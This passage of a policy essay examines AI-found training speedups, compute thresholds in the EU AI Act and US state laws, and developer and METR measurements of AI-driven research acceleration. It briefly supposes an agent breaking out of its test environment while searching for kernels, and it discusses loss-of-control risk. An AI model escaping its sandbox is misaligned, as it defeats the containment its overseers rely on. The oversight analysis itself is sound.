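Larger developers earn more from each discovery, so they can pay for more searches and keep more results to themselves. They also have thousands of chips for testing, and their records of real workloads make a better evaluator than a 168-line simulator. Experience adds to this advantage, as when Meta trains its own models on records of past searches. A small company with the same open tool would start without these advantages.

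Gundlach's result suggests that publishing speedups wouldn't remove large developers' advantage. The transformer design was public from the start, and large developers still gained more from it. Similarly, if every kernel were published, the companies with the most chips would save the most money, but universities and small companies would also get savings they couldn't afford to look for themselves.

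A developer can't count on keeping a single discovery to itself for long, because cheap search helps rivals find it too. For example, anyone with $10, some public code and a suitable test could find a load-balancing method that one company had kept private. DeepSeek made this easier by publishing the code that the search started from. Harder problems should also come within reach as language models improve and their prices fall.

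On present evidence, the second argument is stronger for small, self-contained code that outsiders can test, and the first is stronger for everything that depends on scale. A developer might lose each secret within a year and still stay ahead by finding new ones. No public evidence shows how often this happens, because rivals don't announce when they find a gain that someone else already had.

Rivals' losses also vary a great deal. Klarna gained far more from searching its own code than it could have gained from Google's tiling heuristic, and the same is probably true of many companies with lightly tuned software. Google's secrecy most hurts the few developers that train very large models on TPUs and have already made the easy improvements. These developers are also the best able to run the search themselves.

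## What outsiders can check and what developers must tell them

Secret speedups also make it harder for researchers and regulators to follow AI development. Outsiders can underestimate how much computation a developer gets from its chips, and they can't tell how much of its progress comes from its own AI systems. The EU and several US states require developers to disclose some facts about training and safety, but none of their rules appears to require developers to report a gain as small as Google's 1%.

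### Estimating a training run from outside

Outsiders can estimate the arithmetic in a training run by rearranging the equation for training time:

operations ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Chip makers publish peak speeds, and analysts can sometimes work out the number of chips from sales figures or a data centre's power supply. Only the developer knows the utilisation, so analysts assume a typical value, such as 40%.

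Suppose a developer trains a model on 2,000 chips for 10 million seconds (about 116 days), and each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. Analysts who assume 40% utilisation would estimate that the run used 8 × 10²⁴ operations. If secret kernel improvements have raised utilisation to 66%, the run actually used 1.32 × 10²⁵. The analysts would miss 39% of the operations and wrongly place the model below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

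A gap of that size would require many speedups. A single 1% cut in training time raises utilisation from 40% to about 40.4%, a change much smaller than the usual uncertainty about the number of chips.

Analysts could avoid the problem by estimating training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, since this rule of thumb doesn't involve utilisation. They could even combine the two methods to solve for utilisation, which would reveal a large hidden gain. But developers of leading closed models rarely publish either number.

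### Which gains weaken a compute threshold

Legislators use the amount of arithmetic in a model's training as a rough sign of how capable the model may be. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. California's law on frontier models has a threshold of 10²⁶.

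A faster kernel doesn't help a developer stay below either threshold, because it performs the same operations in less time. In the example above, the developer knows the true total and has to notify the Commission, whatever outside analysts believe. If anything, faster kernels make the duty apply sooner, because the same chips do more arithmetic in a month.

A training recipe that needs less arithmetic does weaken a threshold. If a new recipe halves the operations needed for a model that used to take 1.6 × 10²⁵, an equally capable model takes 8 × 10²⁴, and the presumption no longer applies. Ho and colleagues estimated that the arithmetic needed halves every eight months. At that pace, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations would need 10²⁵ a little over two years later. About 230 successive reductions of 1% would have the same effect.

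The Commission can lower the threshold or designate a model below it as a systemic risk, but it first has to notice that such a model is unusually capable. Regulators therefore have more reason to ask about training recipes than about kernels.

### How developers measure research automation

Kernel searches are part of a larger change in which AI systems do more and more of the work of developing their successors. Anthropic argues that only evidence from inside the companies, not public benchmarks, can show how much this speeds up development. Two developers have begun to publish such evidence.

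In September 2026 Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index, which rates research tasks on a scale devised by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without a human in the loop. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that at AL3 the AI does large chunks of the work under close direction, and at AL4 it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. By August, Claude had reached AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", for 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. It had reached AL3 or higher for more than 90% of that work, but had not reached AL5 in any area.

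The index tracks who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If the 26% were a share of working time and Claude finished its part instantly, research would be 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Claude's help with the other tasks could raise that figure, and the time people spend checking its work would lower it. The index doesn't measure results either, so a kernel search that cuts training time by 1% would get the same rating as one that finds nothing if Claude did the same share of each.

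Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that having AI evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method. It suggests that other developers publish comparable figures regularly. Google, which has described its AI-found speedups in the most detail, does not appear to have published such an index.

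OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported different measures that month. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI output a day at customer prices, and the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025.

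These figures are also hard to convert into a speedup. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that runs for eight hours and fails adds as much to the total as one that succeeds. OpenAI notes that among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. It also notes that its computing power grew along with the number of experiments. Faster kernels may also have let OpenAI run more experiments on the same chips, but it gives no figure for this effect.

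Anthropic also estimated the speedup in its August 2026 Risk Report, writing that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). A private version of the report was less definite. Brinsa writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that the private version's central estimate was just under a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but considered a speedup of more than twofold plausible.

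### What an outside evaluator confirmed

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and studies their risks, was able to read the private version. It worked with Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks to produce its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and interviews with its staff.

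The evaluators concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times possible, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The evaluators guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and they were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

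The evaluators needed inside access to see this. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump. Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The system card for Haiku 5.5, a released Claude model, had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and Infobae reports that the evaluators' figure was higher because they included newer models.

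The most dramatic number came from informal polls, in which staff estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The evaluators regarded this as very weak evidence. They had objected to a similar survey before. In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the survey's small sample and wording. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the company's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do all of it.

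The benchmark result also has weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to grade, and progress on messier work may be slower. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low, which would make the recent pace look better by comparison.

It is unclear how much of the acceleration came from faster kernels. A kernel speedup raises benchmark scores only if the developer uses the saved time to build a better model. If METR measured training compute in operations, its measure includes the extra arithmetic that faster kernels allow, and the finding on compute suggests that kernels were not the main cause. If it measured compute in chip-hours, kernels could explain some of the acceleration.

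Readers can't settle this from the evidence, because Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were aimed at confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. He argued that revealing exactly what drives the speedup would be commercially sensitive and would risk giving others "a roadmap" for going faster. This is one of the clearest reasons any developer has given for keeping such methods private.

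The evaluators had the right to disclose that material had been redacted, and they published a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where the gaps are, which they can't do when a developer deploys a kernel without announcing it.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows why a small difference in the estimate matters. It agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to Brinsa, the evaluators calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. They thought the public would have learned more from "roughly two" than from "less than two".

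The assessment confirms a fast overall pace at one company but doesn't verify the saving from any particular kernel. No outsider appears to have done comparable work at Google or OpenAI.

### Would a developer have to report a 1% gain?

*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. The laws now in force or on their way would do little to change this for an individual speedup.

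| Rule | Must the developer report a 1% training gain? | Nearest duty | Who learns of it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No | Keep documentation that includes training compute, training time and energy use | The EU's AI Office or a national authority, on request |
| EU Code of Practice | No | Report on the model's systemic risks | The AI Office, normally by the time the model goes on the EU market |
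| California SB 53 | No | Summarise any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | The state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Report safety incidents | The state, within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Only if the audit covers such gains | Undergo an independent audit | The auditor, during the audit |

The AI Act comes closest to requiring disclosure of these speedups. Its technical documentation must include the training methods, the main design choices, the number of operations and time that training took, and "other relevant details". An official could read "other relevant details" to include an important kernel, but probably not a tiling heuristic that leaves the finished model unchanged. The time saved by that heuristic would more likely be reflected only in the total training time.

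The Code of Practice, which developers can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act, includes a form for this documentation. On the form, developers report chip-days to the AI Office to one significant figure and operations to two. In the earlier example, 2,000 chips running for 116 days make about 230,000 chip-days, which the developer would enter as 2 × 10⁵. A 1% saving would reduce the total by about 2,300 chip-days, too little to change the entry.

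The form could reveal a much larger gain. From 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations and 2 × 10⁵ chip-days, the AI Office would calculate a utilisation of about 75%. If utilisation had been the 40% that outside analysts assumed, the same calculation would have given about 46%. Rounding makes both results too high, but the difference between them is obvious. The AI Office has to request the form first, and it would still not know whether AI or human engineers had found the improvements.

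It also couldn't freely publish what it learned. The Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, including source code, and to request only the information they strictly need. These rules limit public scrutiny, but they also ease some of a developer's worry about sharing information with a regulator.

The Code's other relevant part, on systemic risk, lists the automation of AI research among the capabilities that developers should consider, so a system like AlphaEvolve could come up in a report on the model that powers it. The report would describe what the model can do and what risks follow, but would not need to list each improved kernel.

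California's SB 53 is unusual because it covers models that a company uses only internally, as the most capable ones often are at first. Large developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use and send summaries of their assessments to the state. A faster kernel creates no such risk by itself. Research automation could count as a risk if the developer thinks it makes a model harder to control, but the developer decides what its assessment includes.

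OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how one company meets these duties. It serves as both the company's safety framework in California and a public summary under the EU Code. Its main risk categories are cybersecurity, chemical and other mass-casualty weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. A training speedup would fit only under loss of control, and only as part of a wider account of AI systems improving themselves.

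California also lets companies remove trade secrets from the documents they publish. A company that does this must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. An official who learned of a hidden speedup could in principle look for it in the full version, but would find it only if the developer had written it down.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, after amendments, closely resembles California's law. Its main addition is a shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents, which California normally sets at 15 days. A successful kernel search isn't an incident under either law. If an agent broke out of its test environment while looking for a better kernel, the developer might have to report the escape but could leave out the kernel's speedup.

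Illinois's SB 315 relies on independent audits, which could cover more in practice. An auditor who examines how a developer monitors research automation might ask for records of gains found by AI. If the auditor checks only whether the company followed its own safety framework, they would have no reason to ask for those records unless the framework mentioned such gains.

### Evaluators and auditors by agreement

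Developers have promised some access that the law doesn't require. After its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of AI development in September 2026, Anthropic said it would embed outside evaluators in the company. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that the evaluators are to have access comparable to employees' to internal processes, systems and data. Raj adds that they will verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key metrics. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he supported the idea, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

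An evaluator with that much access could check a kernel speedup in an afternoon by timing the old and new versions on the same chips. Checking Google's 1% figure would take longer because the evaluator would need a representative part of a Gemini training run.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for internal controls and an outside auditor. It has no legal force and, like the promises about evaluators, leaves open whether anyone will look at efficiency gains.

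The earlier assessment at Anthropic was separate from the embedded-evaluator plan, but it gives some idea of what to expect from it. NDTV reports that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although developers give it access and computing credits. Refusing payment avoids one conflict of interest, but the evaluators still depend on the company's cooperation and on what it lets them publish.

### Reporting the total without the code

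Several organisations want developers to report more about automated research. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) proposes that developers track compute multipliers, which measure how much computing power better methods save. A method that needs half the computing power for the same result has a multiplier of 2, and Google's 1% saving is a multiplier of about 1.01. The paper also recommends common standards for reporting test results without exposing private information.

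OpenAI has asked for rules that would bind its competitors as well as itself. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a federal framework and reports early signs that AI is accelerating its own development. A summary quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* describes independent assessments that would keep policymakers informed about this acceleration. The assessments would follow standards from CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI models. OpenAI later asked Congress for mandatory regulation with shared measures of progress.

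The company has a commercial interest in these rules, since its blueprint would replace state laws on the same risks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* makes a more practical criticism, that the blueprint's obligations have to be met in sequence and have unstated prerequisites, even though they read like a list. For efficiency gains, one obvious prerequisite is an agreed way to measure them.

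A fixed training job could serve as a yardstick for software speedups. Each developer would keep a medium-sized job and rerun it every year on the same chips with its current software. This design is an illustration with invented numbers, and no regulator has adopted it.

1. Last year, the job took 1,000 chip-days to reach a set test score.
2. With this year's software it takes 880, so all the improvements together save 12%.
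3. Engineers switch off the changes that AI systems found and run the job again. It now takes 950 chip-days.
4. The AI-found changes therefore save 70 of 950 chip-days, or 7.4%.

The developer reports the 12% and the 7.4%, along with the number of operations in each run. If that number stayed the same, the gains came from doing the arithmetic faster, as with a tiling heuristic. If it fell, the developer found a recipe that needs less arithmetic and may have weakened a compute threshold. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, a run of 1,000 chip-days costs $48,000, which is trivial for a large developer.

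If some of the improvements overlap, the yardstick measures what they save together, which a list of separate announcements can't show.

The yardstick would miss some gains, however. A kernel written for a new chip wouldn't speed up a job on the old one, so developers would have to update the yardstick with each generation of hardware. A medium-sized job may also run well even when a very large one would lose time moving data between chips. The yardstick doesn't cover inference or scheduling, which would need their own tests.

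A regulator could collect the exact percentages in confidence and publish only a range, such as 5–10%, perhaps six months later. Developers would accept this more easily than publishing exact figures, though public figures would help more researchers. Either would be more useful than what is available now, which is a kernel figure from one company and an automation index from another.

### Would the total help rivals?

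Developers can fairly object that any disclosure helps their competitors, since even a bare figure tells rivals that a better method exists.

A yearly total gives rivals only a weak clue about where to search, because it doesn't show whether a developer gained from attention kernels, matrix multiplication or a new training recipe. Google revealed more when it announced a 23% speedup for one kernel.

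Anthropic's conduct supports this reply. McCandlish defended withholding "exactly what is driving the speedup", but the company let its evaluators publish the overall figure of 1.9. If publishing a total for research as a whole is acceptable, it is hard to see why publishing one for training efficiency would be too dangerous.

His safety argument deserves more weight when applied to methods. If a published method lets every developer train a given model with half the arithmetic, dangerous capabilities may spread sooner, and a later correction can't undo that. This is a good reason to keep some code out of public reports, but a poor one for withholding totals from a regulator legally required to protect them.

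### Can a company game the total?

A developer could easily manipulate an unchecked total. It could measure speedups against slow software, which makes them look larger, as Anthropic's 52-fold benchmark speedup shows on a larger scale. It could tune its kernels to the test, so that they gain less on real models than on the test. It could also stop counting a change as AI-found once an engineer has rewritten a few lines.

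Developers may want to overstate or understate the figure. A company about to sell shares, as Anthropic was in November 2026, might want investors to see rapid progress. A company close to a threshold that would slow its research has a reason to report less progress. Regulators therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming every figure is too high.

Honest mistakes are possible as well, as Sakana AI's false speedups showed.

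An embedded evaluator could resolve much of this by inspection. They could choose which past software to use as the baseline, run the job without warning and compare the result with a recent production run. They could also use search logs to help identify which changes an AI system had proposed. Credit for joint work would still be disputed, but the evaluator could report a range, counting the disputed changes as AI-found in one figure and excluding them from the other.

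A reported total would be weak evidence without an outside check. The assessment at Anthropic suggests that such a check can work, because evaluators who saw the private data concluded that the public report understated the acceleration. It also shows that access isn't enough if the company can remove most of the evidence afterward. A mandatory rule should at least let evaluators publish the total without the company's permission.

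### Are small gains a safety matter?

A 1% cut in training time is not a safety matter on its own, so reporting rules should not be designed around single gains of this size. Requiring a report for each one would give regulators too many trivial documents to read and take up time that engineers could spend on better tests.

The objection is weaker against a yearly total, since fifty gains like this would together have the same effect as having 1.65 times as many chips. Developers are also unlikely to leave the saved capacity idle. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August 2026, the computing power allocated to them in the workloads it analysed fell by 59.2% in a week, and work on other models absorbed about 85% of the difference. Security restrictions freed that capacity, rather than a speedup, but the case shows how quickly researchers find uses for spare chips.

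A reporting threshold would limit paperwork. For example, a developer might report only when its total for the year passed 10%, or when AI-found changes cut the arithmetic needed for the yardstick by more than 5%. Regulators would have to revise these illustrative numbers as they learned what is normal.

They would also have to decide what should happen when the total is high. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that neither company whose automation metrics it discusses has proposed a level at which those metrics would trigger limits. The early-warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy comes closest, but the company and its evaluators disagreed about whether its models had plausibly crossed it.

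IFP, a US think tank, proposes setting thresholds for the automated research activities most likely to pose severe risks. If a developer crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move resources from those activities to safety research or to putting existing AI to use. Kernel search would probably rank low among these risks, but regulators would still need to measure total efficiency gains to know how much more research a developer could do with the chips it already has.
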